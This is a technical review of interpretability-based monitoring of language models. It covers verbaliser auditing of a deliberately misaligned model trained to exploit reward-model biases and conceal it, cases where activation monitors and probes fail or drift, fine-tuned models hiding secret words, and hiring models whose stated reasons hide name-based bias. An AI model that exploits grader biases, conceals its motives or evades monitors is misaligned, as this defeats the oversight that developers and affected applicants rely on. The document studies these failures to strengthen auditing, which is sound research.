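An auditor may see every odd thing a model does and still not know why it does it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. According to this study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher grades to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

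The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no knowledge of the earlier research. It could question the model and, depending on the trial, use a verbaliser, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the odd behaviours.

Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with a verbaliser and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbaliser over the response, and found descriptions that connected the chocolate with known biases of reward models.

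Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The researchers had trained their autoencoder on general text, which did not include the documents about the invented study. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, so the auditor could use it to find separate quirks but not what they had in common. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the misaligned model.

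The verbaliser's training text did not include the documents either, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the verbaliser drew out this knowledge. The wins are therefore ambiguous evidence about what the activations contain, although an auditor may not care where a correct clue comes from. Repeating the contest with a verbaliser that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much the copied knowledge contributed.

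The researchers also knew which layer to read, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model. The output of verbalisers trained on a later layer included specific biases but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train several verbalisers on different layers.

When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and the verbaliser gave no benefit. Auditors did worse when they could also search the data from later training. They seem to have assumed that the fault lay there, and mostly looked in the wrong place. The verbaliser did help in that condition.

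Other comparisons favour outside methods more clearly. According to Denamganaï, tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs beat internal tools, including activation oracles, on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. In a study of models trained to keep secrets, writing the first words of the model's answer for it revealed more than the internal methods did.

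### Reading the original run or a rerun

Oldfield and colleagues found that activation monitors lose little accuracy when they read a rerun of a conversation instead of the original run.

In the main task, four open models judged stories from online forums in which people asked whether they had been in the wrong. The user hinted at the verdict they preferred, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The models' written reasoning was turned off, so the monitors could not find the answer there.

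| What the monitor used | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same text, replayed under a new system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same text, reformatted as one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the user's message | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's relative confidence in its two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |

The wording evidently mattered more than the original activations. The last row is also striking because it uses only one number from the original run. If the model preferred the hinted answer by only a small margin, it would probably have chosen the other one without the hint.

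Reading the original run helped more on difficult cases. Oldfield and colleagues picked out stories in which a light paraphrase changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these, and the confidence score fell by as much as 0.275. Monitors that read the original run had the highest average AUC for all four models, often by a relatively large margin. They also did better at predicting the effect of a hint the model had not yet seen.

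All of these monitors, including the ones that read a rerun, use the target model's own activations. The study therefore doesn't show how a separate model that reads only the transcript would compare. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets up such a comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 receives a transcript and a claim about how the target model would have behaved if something had been different, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some trials it can also use an internal tool, such as an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that when Karvonen and colleagues studied this kind of prediction, the internal tools gave no insight beyond the chain of thought.

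That result is serious evidence against internal tools, but it has limits. The predictor in *Would this change your answer?* could read the target's internals but not change them, so it could not run the steering experiments that have given some of the best evidence for such tools. A readable chain of thought may also have been enough to answer many of the questions, so the comparison could turn out differently for models that write down less of their reasoning.

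### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers could settle much of this by testing internal monitors and transcript readers on the same labelled cases, with the same false-alarm rate and the same budget. Gao comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. In two of four settings, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, adding activations to the visible history helped monitors catch substantially more cases at low false-alarm rates. The combined monitors had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds set for 5% false alarms they caught only 64% and 72% of cases. In a third setting, predicting whether an agent would obey an instruction planted by an attacker, an activation monitor with an AUC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases at a threshold set the same way. Researchers who compare monitors by AUC alone could therefore choose the wrong one.

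Cost is harder to equalise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prices a transcript reader mainly by the tokens it reads and writes:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written

Suppose an input token costs one unit and an output token costs five. A reader that goes through a 10,000-token transcript and writes a 500-token verdict costs 10,000 + 5 × 500 = 12,500 units. A verbaliser of the same size that writes 500 tokens about each of 50 activations costs at least 5 × 25,000 = 125,000 units, and another model must still read the descriptions. The same money could pay for ten attempts by the transcript reader, or for a larger model in its place. Model size can matter a lot. On one set of attacks in the benchmark, a reader that follows the conversation in sequence had an AUC of 0.98 with a model of 27 billion parameters, but 0.81 with one of 2 billion.

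A probe takes almost no compute by comparison, so the useful test is whether adding its score improves a monitor that reads transcripts. Denamganaï cites a study of deception probes in which the gain was weak. On the one dataset where the text was enough to determine whether a statement was true, adding the score made the monitor worse.

The choice of cases matters as much as the budget. Denamganaï proposes a shared benchmark in which every kind of monitor chooses between the same competing accounts, and each internal monitor is scored by how much it improves on the transcript reader. Some cases should depend on internal states that the researchers have planted. Kaplan's result is a reason to also let the outside team spend its budget on new questions and different settings, such as turning the reasoning off. If the team can expose the planted state that way, access to the activations is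 convenient but not necessary.

The test would also need many more positive cases than Gao's 38. With 38 cases, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/38), or 8 percentage points, so the test could miss a sizeable difference between two monitors. With 400 cases, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

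## Do internal readings keep their meaning when the model or its users change?

A company that trains a probe in March may still be running it in September. By then the company has probably updated the model, and its customers may be asking about different things. If the probe's score has risen, the inputs may have changed, the model may respond differently to the same inputs, or the probe may no longer measure what it measured in March.

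### Separating the causes

Suppose the probe's average score was 0.10 in March and 0.22 in September. Engineers can't tell from these two figures whether the users or the model caused the rise, but they can find out by running both months' prompts through both versions of the model.

| Average score | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| March prompts | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| September prompts | 0.14 | 0.22 |

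The September prompts score 0.04 higher than the March prompts on the old model, so that part of the rise comes from the inputs. The March prompts score 0.06 higher on the new model than on the old one, so that part comes from the update. The remaining 0.02 is an interaction, because the update raised scores by 0.08 on the September prompts but only 0.06 on the March prompts.

0.22 − 0.10 = 0.04 (inputs) + 0.06 (model) + 0.02 (interaction)

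The company can get the 0.10 and the 0.22 from ordinary traffic. To get the 0.16, it needs a fixed set of test prompts to send to every version. To get the 0.14, it needs the old model. Customers who use a model through an API may no longer have access to the old version. Without it, engineers can still attribute 0.06 to the update, but they can't tell how much of the other 0.06 came from the inputs and how much from the interaction.

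A fixed set of prompts doesn't rule out a fault in the probe, though. Suppose the probe flags requests for help with cyberattacks, and the fixed set has 1,000 prompts, 200 of them attacks. Updating the model doesn't change which prompts are attacks, so if the number of flags rises from 100 to 160, the probe must be reading the new model differently. You need labels to tell whether the extra flags are attacks that the probe used to miss or false alarms. A steady count can also hide a fault, because the probe could still flag 100 prompts while the share of attacks among them fell from 90% to 40%.

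Traits of the model itself, such as sycophancy, are harder to check because an update can change the traits themselves, and the old labels then no longer apply. Someone has to judge the new model's answers and check whether the probe still scores the sycophantic ones above the frank ones.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

Duan ran this kind of check on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes requests, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, and measured each probe's AUC again on the same labelled prompts.

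Five of the updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small extra matrices instead of the original weights. Three LoRA updates taught general instruction-following, safety and the removal of personal information. Three more merged the same matrices into the weights, and the last, QLoRA, fine-tuned a model that was already quantised.

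| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.8–3.3% of cases | none |
| LoRA, merged or not | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage came from fine-tuning rather than from how the company serves the model. QLoRA did the most damage, although the same quantisation without fine-tuning did very little.

Some probes also degraded more often than others. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for refusal. Some of the updates retrained how the model handles personal information, which may be why those probes degraded most often. But safety training hardly affected the refusal probes, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily make the probe for it less accurate.

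A small loss of AUC can hide a larger loss at the threshold a company would use. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUC in the median case, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. (With so few harmless test prompts, that figure is rough.)

These percentages come from 2,520 cases, each testing one probe after one update. The cases provide less evidence than that number suggests, because Duan trained 30 closely related probes for every combination of model and task, five at each of six layers. There are only 84 distinct combinations of model, task and update. The high-stakes prompts were also synthetic, built from matched templates. Excluding them doesn't weaken the main result, as the rate of large drops is then 2.5% for quantisation and 48–59% for fine-tuning.

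### Repairing a stale probe without labels

A probe may perform worse after fine-tuning because the information it reads has been removed, or because that information now lies along a different direction. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had evidently moved.

If so, engineers may be able to move it back. They run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations, and fit a map A that turns each new activation into something close to its old partner. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activation:

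score = probe(A · h_new)

Suppose a toy probe reads only the first of two numbers. In the old model, a harmful prompt gives (2, 3) and a harmless one gives (1, 0), so the harmful prompt scores higher, by 2 to 1. An update rotates every activation by about 37 degrees. The harmful prompt now gives (−0.2, 3.6) and the harmless one (0.8, 0.6), and the probe ranks them the wrong way round. The map that rotates activations back has the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the harmful prompt,

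A · h_new = (0.8 × −0.2 + 0.6 × 3.6, −0.6 × −0.2 + 0.8 × 3.6) = (2, 3)

and the original score returns. To fit this map, engineers only have to know which two activations came from the same prompt. They don't have to know which prompts are harmful.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe was still good enough to leave alone, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. This standard was lenient, and the actual recoveries were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13–0.15 AUC and returned to 0.85–0.86, against 0.855 originally. Performance got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation, so the repair depends on matching the right activations.

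Realignment is a sensible repair for a probe that recognises cyberattacks, but it is risky for a persona vector, which tracks a trait of the model itself. Duan's four tasks all classify prompts, whose correct labels stay the same after an update, whereas a model's traits can change. Suppose an update makes a model more sycophantic on every prompt, raising its average sycophancy score from 2.0 to 3.8. A map fitted to turn new activations into old ones could bring the score back to about 2.0 and hide the drift that the monitor is supposed to detect.

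Companies with many probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan trained a program to predict which probes would lose the most AUC after a model update, using only information available before the update. For kinds of update that were not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For a model that was not in its training data, it was barely better than the table. Duan recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tuning and using the predictions only to decide which to check first.

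### Probes that survived larger changes

Some probes hold up much better than Duan's results suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had only been pretrained, to detect unsafe requests. Tsatsos then applied the probes to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

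In the successor models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those they were trained on, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set.

A rotation of 30 degrees weakens a probe only modestly. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe 30 degrees off the best direction keeps cos 30° = 87% of the separation between them. This lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98% of the separation, perhaps because activations had partly rotated in directions that the probe ignores.

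The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Duan's most stable probes, those for refusal, used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's training set. They disagree mainly on other prompts, where Duan's probes for harmful requests often deteriorated and Tsatsos's didn't. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens while Duan used only the last one, which might contribute to the difference, but neither study tested this.

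How well a probe keeps working as a model changes can depend heavily on the probe's design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to forecast a model's benchmark performance as its pretraining continued. One design, trained on a checkpoint from step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final model. Another design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

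An old threshold can stop working even if the AUC is stable. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but the number of alarms goes up. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38–68%.

### The same model with different users

The performance of Tsatsos's probes fell more when the prompts changed than when the model changed. On the original models, AUC was 0.88–0.93 for prompts similar to the training set and 0.67–0.84 for prompts from another benchmark. At a threshold where the probes caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first group, they caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in the second.

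One reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise prompts that sound harmful. The first collection pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person, so alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful questions. On that collection, the probes' AUC was 0.15–0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text. On the other benchmark, the advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model.

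Realignment can't fix this because the model hasn't changed. The company needs to collect labelled examples of what its users now ask and set the threshold again. It may also need to retrain the probe. A fixed set of test prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe would be as accurate on them as before.

### A correct reading that no longer predicts behaviour

A probe can also stay accurate while the model starts to use the information differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models failed to do so in their answers and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

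Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news articles to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages. Probes that read activations at the texts themselves changed little. An engineer who checked such a probe against the true authorship would have missed the change in the model's answers.

After an update, engineers using a monitor to predict behaviour have to confirm both that the probe still detects the information and that a high reading still goes with the behaviour.

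### Verbalisers on updated models

A verbaliser takes far more work to replace than a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, so a company would rather not repeat it for every update. Their verbalisers for Claude usually start from a version of the model taken early in post-training. These verbalisers also seem to work on the pretrained model and on other branches of the same model, though the researchers say they did not study this carefully.

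*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, September 2026) provides firmer evidence. The study used three copies of each of four open models, twelve in all. Each copy had been further trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalisers for the original models, applied to these copies without further training, named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions.

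The descriptions did not depend on the prompts to reveal the word. Where all three copies of a model had processed identical text, descriptions named the copy's own secret 12–25% of the time and another copy's secret at most 2.8% of the time. The verbaliser also couldn't have got the word from its own weights, because it started as a copy of the original model, which had not been taught a secret. That was a possible explanation in Anthropic's auditing contest, where the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model. But the original model already had the concept "moon", and a verbaliser may do worse with something entirely new. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracles recovered facts about invented people from fine-tuned open models only about 14% of the time.

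The method also works less well after larger changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how well unchanged autoencoders could rebuild the activations of such copies, with 20 secret words for each model. The table shows the average change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

| Model | Prompts about the secret | Neutral prompts |
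|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The largest model's FVE fell the most, and it fell further on the subject of the model's fine-tuning, where an auditor would most want a good description. It was still about as high as the original Qwen's. Qwen's gains don't necessarily mean that its descriptions became truer.

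The hardest test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a relative of the original Qwen trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. This test comes closer to full retraining than any of the other tests on verbalisers. The reconstruction was so poor that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the old autoencoder unusable on this model.

A verbaliser that still works after an update can also describe the update directly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the copy's at the same token and gave the verbaliser the difference. The descriptions recovered most of the secret words, sometimes from tokens before the user's message. They were less informative about copies trained on harmful advice. An auditing agent that read them scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what the training had done, compared with 3.55 for the best rival method and 1.80 for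 an agent that could only question the models.

### Retraining the reader

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that replacing a failed verbaliser with one trained on the updated model can create a blind spot. They trained activation oracles on copies of Qwen3 8B that were hiding a word, and asked the oracles to name it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model gave the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for one trained on a copy hiding the same word.

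A probe could still detect the secret word inside the failing oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from a band of middle layers made it more likely to name the word. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to treat the secret as background, because it was present in all the training activations but was hardly ever the answer to a training question. The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and every oracle was less accurate at reading those copies. The experiment covered only five words and one model.

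Still, the result is worrying for monitoring, because a lasting change in a model's character would also be present in every activation. A company that retrains its reader after an update should probably keep the old reader and compare the outputs of the two.

It could also leave the reader unchanged and translate the activations, much as Duan did for probes. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) connected several models to the existing verbaliser for Qwen2.5 7B through small trained adapters. A classifier that looked for behavioural information in the verbaliser's descriptions was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen's own activations and 84.9–94.4% of the time for those of the other models. Since this worked across different models, it might also work when a model is completely retrained. However, an adapter could hide a real change, just as a realignment map could.

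### Testing across full retraining

Duan's updates all kept the model's architecture and tokens, and even Tsatsos's successors came from the same base models as the probes. But a company's next major model may start from random weights. Its activations may also have a different number of dimensions, and taking their dot product with an old direction would then require a map between the two spaces.

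Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could settle most of this because they have every version of their own models. They could freeze a set of probes and verbalisers, run them on each later version, including one trained from scratch, and check them against labelled cases before and after realignment. They would need to report recall and false alarms at the original threshold as well as AUC. In some versions, the developers should deliberately strengthen a trait, such as sycophancy, by a known amount. If realignment removed that increase from the scores, the repaired monitor would be unsafe to use for monitoring drift.

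## When does an internal reading show bias?

Suppose a probe can read applicants' race from the activations of a bank's lending model, and keeps working after every update. This doesn't show that the model discriminates, because a model can represent a person's gender, race or first language, perhaps inferred from a name, without using it in a decision. The model behind the stray Russian replies did act on its guess about the user's first language, but the evidence for this was the replies themselves.

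### The gap in decisions and the attribute inside

To find unequal treatment, researchers start with the decisions:

gap = share of group A that gets a favourable decision − share of group B that does

In real traffic, a gap may come from differences in income or experience. Researchers can rule these out with paired applications that are identical except for the name. Pairs in which both applicants get the same decision cancel out, which leaves

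gap = (pairs where only A succeeds − pairs where only B succeeds) / all pairs

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, decide on 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. In 12 pairs the model approved only the applicant with a typically white name, and in 10 only the applicant with a typically Black name. The gap in approval rates is (12 − 10)/1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the split in these 22 pairs with coin tosses. Twenty-two tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 about 83% of the time, so there is no sign of bias here. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 points, which makes a large gap on applications like these unlikely.

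The internal measure is how well a probe, or a verbaliser's description, recovers the attribute from the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann used a simpler measure, averaging the difference between the two activations in each pair. This average grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the model. Pairs of names from the same racial group gave much smaller differences, so the model evidently represented race, or something close to it, even though it approved both groups equally often.

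Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found something similar for gender. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. A probe recovered the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but the name had no significant effect on the documents. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe read a small Llama model and the test of the documents seems to have used GPT-4. Phrasing did affect the documents, which were plainer and less formal when the researchers rewrote the requests with more of the hedges, tag questions and "we" that linguists associate with women's writing. A man who writes this way would presumably get the plainer document too.

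A gap can also appear when the attribute is barely detectable inside the model. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) appended questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to real conversations whose users had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. Three open models gave slightly different advice to different groups. Where the salary gaps were statistically significant, they averaged $342 between the groups furthest apart, while recommendations for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. Probes recovered the users' attributes poorly, and the topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the attributes did. A model can therefore treat groups differently because they talk about different things, even if it doesn't identify who belongs to which group. Similarly,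 *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which hiring tools could disadvantage a group even though they never received the protected attribute.

### What a chatbot represents about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that showed users its estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers had two language models role-play users with a given attribute, and trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations during these conversations. The best probes were 94–98% accurate. A dashboard beside the chat displayed the probes' readings, and users could change a reading, which shifted the model's activations along the corresponding direction.

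The chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant in the user study made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the itinerary to eight days.

Across the 19 participants, the probes' accuracy averaged 78% after six turns of conversation. Over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Although the probe got his gender wrong, it correctly showed how the model was treating him, which is what someone investigating bias needs to know.

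The high accuracies on the role-played conversations are weaker evidence than they seem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without a language model.

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

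The role-playing models had instructions to make the attribute show, so the text revealed it. Garg concludes that these accuracies can't establish that Llama 2 has a model of its user, though it may well have one. The interventions are better evidence because changing the direction changed the answers.

A probe can also pick up a quirk of its training data. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), probes learned to recognise white patients from mentions of languages and countries in medical notes. The resulting direction pointed strongly towards words such as "Russia", because Russian was the most common language among white patients in the data. An engineer who labelled that direction "white" and monitored it would partly be monitoring references to Russia.

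### Removing the attribute and rerunning the decision

Researchers can connect the two measurements by running the paired applications, then running them again with the activations edited so that the attribute's direction no longer separates the groups. If the edit shrinks a gap of 10 points to 2, the model was probably using whatever information lies along that direction.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests language models for bias in hiring. It uses 111 real résumés from people in information technology, with the names varied to signal race and gender. The models were told not to discriminate and had to decide whom to interview. In this simple setting, the racial gaps were below about 2 points in the four open models tested.

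The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic context, such as the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gaps in the study reached 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps of 6–9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The phrases praising diversity in Meta's text might have explained the direction of the gap, but cutting them made little difference.

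The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the name had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model gave neutral-sounding reasons every time.

To edit the open models, they averaged activations for each group over a separate set of invented scenarios and took the difference as the direction. They rescaled it so that numbers that vary a lot did not dominate, and gave it length 1. If u is this direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores along it, each activation v becomes

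v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), and the two groups average 1 and 5 along it, so b = 3. An applicant with the activation (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The edit subtracts 2u, leaving (1.8, 2.4), which scores 3. Every other applicant also ends up at 3, so scores along u no longer distinguish the groups. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every token and every layer.

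The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered scores by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Most of these drops are small, but a company might hesitate to use the edit on Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names. The researchers instead listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Editing the race direction, which came from other data, removed most of this gap. A college can also signal prestige and region, but this result suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, and that deleting names would not have made the models fair.

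These gaps don't run in the same direction in every hiring system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) of a different kind of tool, which searches résumés by comparing embeddings. That tool favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, confirmed much of the hiring result without looking inside any model. Their program used a language model to read a few applications and suggest attributes that might influence a decision. It then added or removed each attribute in hundreds or thousands of applications and tested whether the decisions changed. On a version of the same résumés, the models again favoured women and Black candidates, by 3–5 points, and mostly left gender and race out of their reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, mentioning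 one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

An auditor can find hidden unequal treatment from a model's behaviour alone, but the chain of thought is a poor guide to it. With access to the activations, the auditor can also test what causes it and, in open models at least, reduce it.

### What steering can and can't show

Researchers sometimes amplify an attribute instead of removing it. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 applications with white names that Gemma 3 12B had approved, and added the average difference between Black and white applications to the model's activations. Adding 40 times this difference in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. They conclude that testing only outputs is not enough, because a model can seem fair while it still holds information that could change its decisions.

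The average difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so the multiplied push was about 40%, far more than a change of name produces. At its normal size, the difference had left the approval rates equal. The experiment shows that the direction could affect a mortgage decision, but not that it normally does. The amplified difference also pushed decisions against Black applicants, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that the same model favoured Black candidates for jobs. The tasks are different, but an auditor who used the amplified result to predict bias in hiring would have been wrong about which group the model favoured.

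A model that looks fair in a simple test may still show bias in a more realistic one. Gemma 3 12B looked fair in Karvonen and Marks's simple test, but not after they added details about an employer. The mortgage applications also contained little detail, and nobody knows whether a realistic bank prompt would reveal bias.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how expert the model takes a person to be, which is closer to the hiring decision than race or gender. To get a direction for expertise, they subtracted average activations for sentences by self-described novices from those for sentences by experts. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards "novice" cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95% to 41%, so this direction can influence hiring. They also report that a user's race and gender shifted the expertise score even where the reading level of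 the model's answers stayed the same. It is unclear how firm this result is, because they report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption of their main chart.

An edit can also weaken a model's stereotypes without removing its ability to recognise demographic groups. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 9B. This weakened the model's associations between professions and race or gender, but the model could still identify which group a name was typical of. In a task about education, however, switching off one set of features made the answers more skewed. A model edited to reduce bias therefore needs the same outcome test as the original model.

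### Following bias over time

A model that treats groups equally at launch may not do so a year later. Xie suggests monitoring error rates for separate subgroups after deployment, along with other scores. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict clinical risk, runs CUSUM charts on measures of fairness between patient groups and reports the charts' average run length and detection delay. It presents this as a first attempt, well short of a validated clinical tool.

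The main difficulty is that small groups provide few observations. In the earlier chatbot example, a CUSUM chart needed about 2,000 answers to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, which takes two days if the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day. If the rise affects only a group that makes up 5% of users, a separate chart for that group needs 40 days to collect as many answers. The overall error rate rises only to 2.05%, so the company's main chart is unlikely to detect the change any sooner.

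A group may be too small to show statistically that it was treated unfairly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the decisions would have to be. If a system refuses half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of ten must be refused before the difference is statistically significant. If it refuses 90%, even a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 members. This is because, at that rate, 35 applicants would all be refused by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), compared with 35% of the time for ten applicants.

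Checking one group at a time may miss poor performance for people who belong to several, such as older women with little English. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) instead tests the claim that the model performs well enough for every subgroup above a minimum size. The auditor can keep collecting cases and stop at any point. They don't have to identify the worst-served group to reject the claim.

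All this requires knowing who is in which group, and companies often don't. They could guess, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large and the guesses are right 80% of the time for each. Of the people labelled A, 80% are in A and 20% are in B, and the reverse is true for those labelled B. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions,

measured gap = (0.8 − 0.2) × true gap

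so a 5-point gap looks like 3 points. Real guesses may be much worse. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a strong reasoning model, to infer seven attributes from real conversations. It did better than always naming the commonest group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Errors can also be related to the decisions. If a probe really detects phrasing, for example, a gap between the people it labels men and women may just be a gap between two styles of writing.

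Paired applications avoid these problems because the tester chooses the names and can write as many pairs as the test needs. A company could send the same pairs to every version of its model and measure the distance between the paired activations. If that distance grew, the company would have a reason to run a larger test of outcomes. But pairs that differ only in a name can't detect bias that enters through topics or phrasing, so the company still needs to check outcomes for real applicants.

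### Is the guess itself a privacy harm?

A company that used a probe to fill in missing labels would be recording a guess about something its customers had chosen not to disclose. The record could leak, or another department could use it for advertising or even for the decisions it was meant to help check. Seven of the 19 participants in the study by Chen and colleagues worried about privacy, and five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. Wrong guesses can also hurt people, and in that study they were more common for women.

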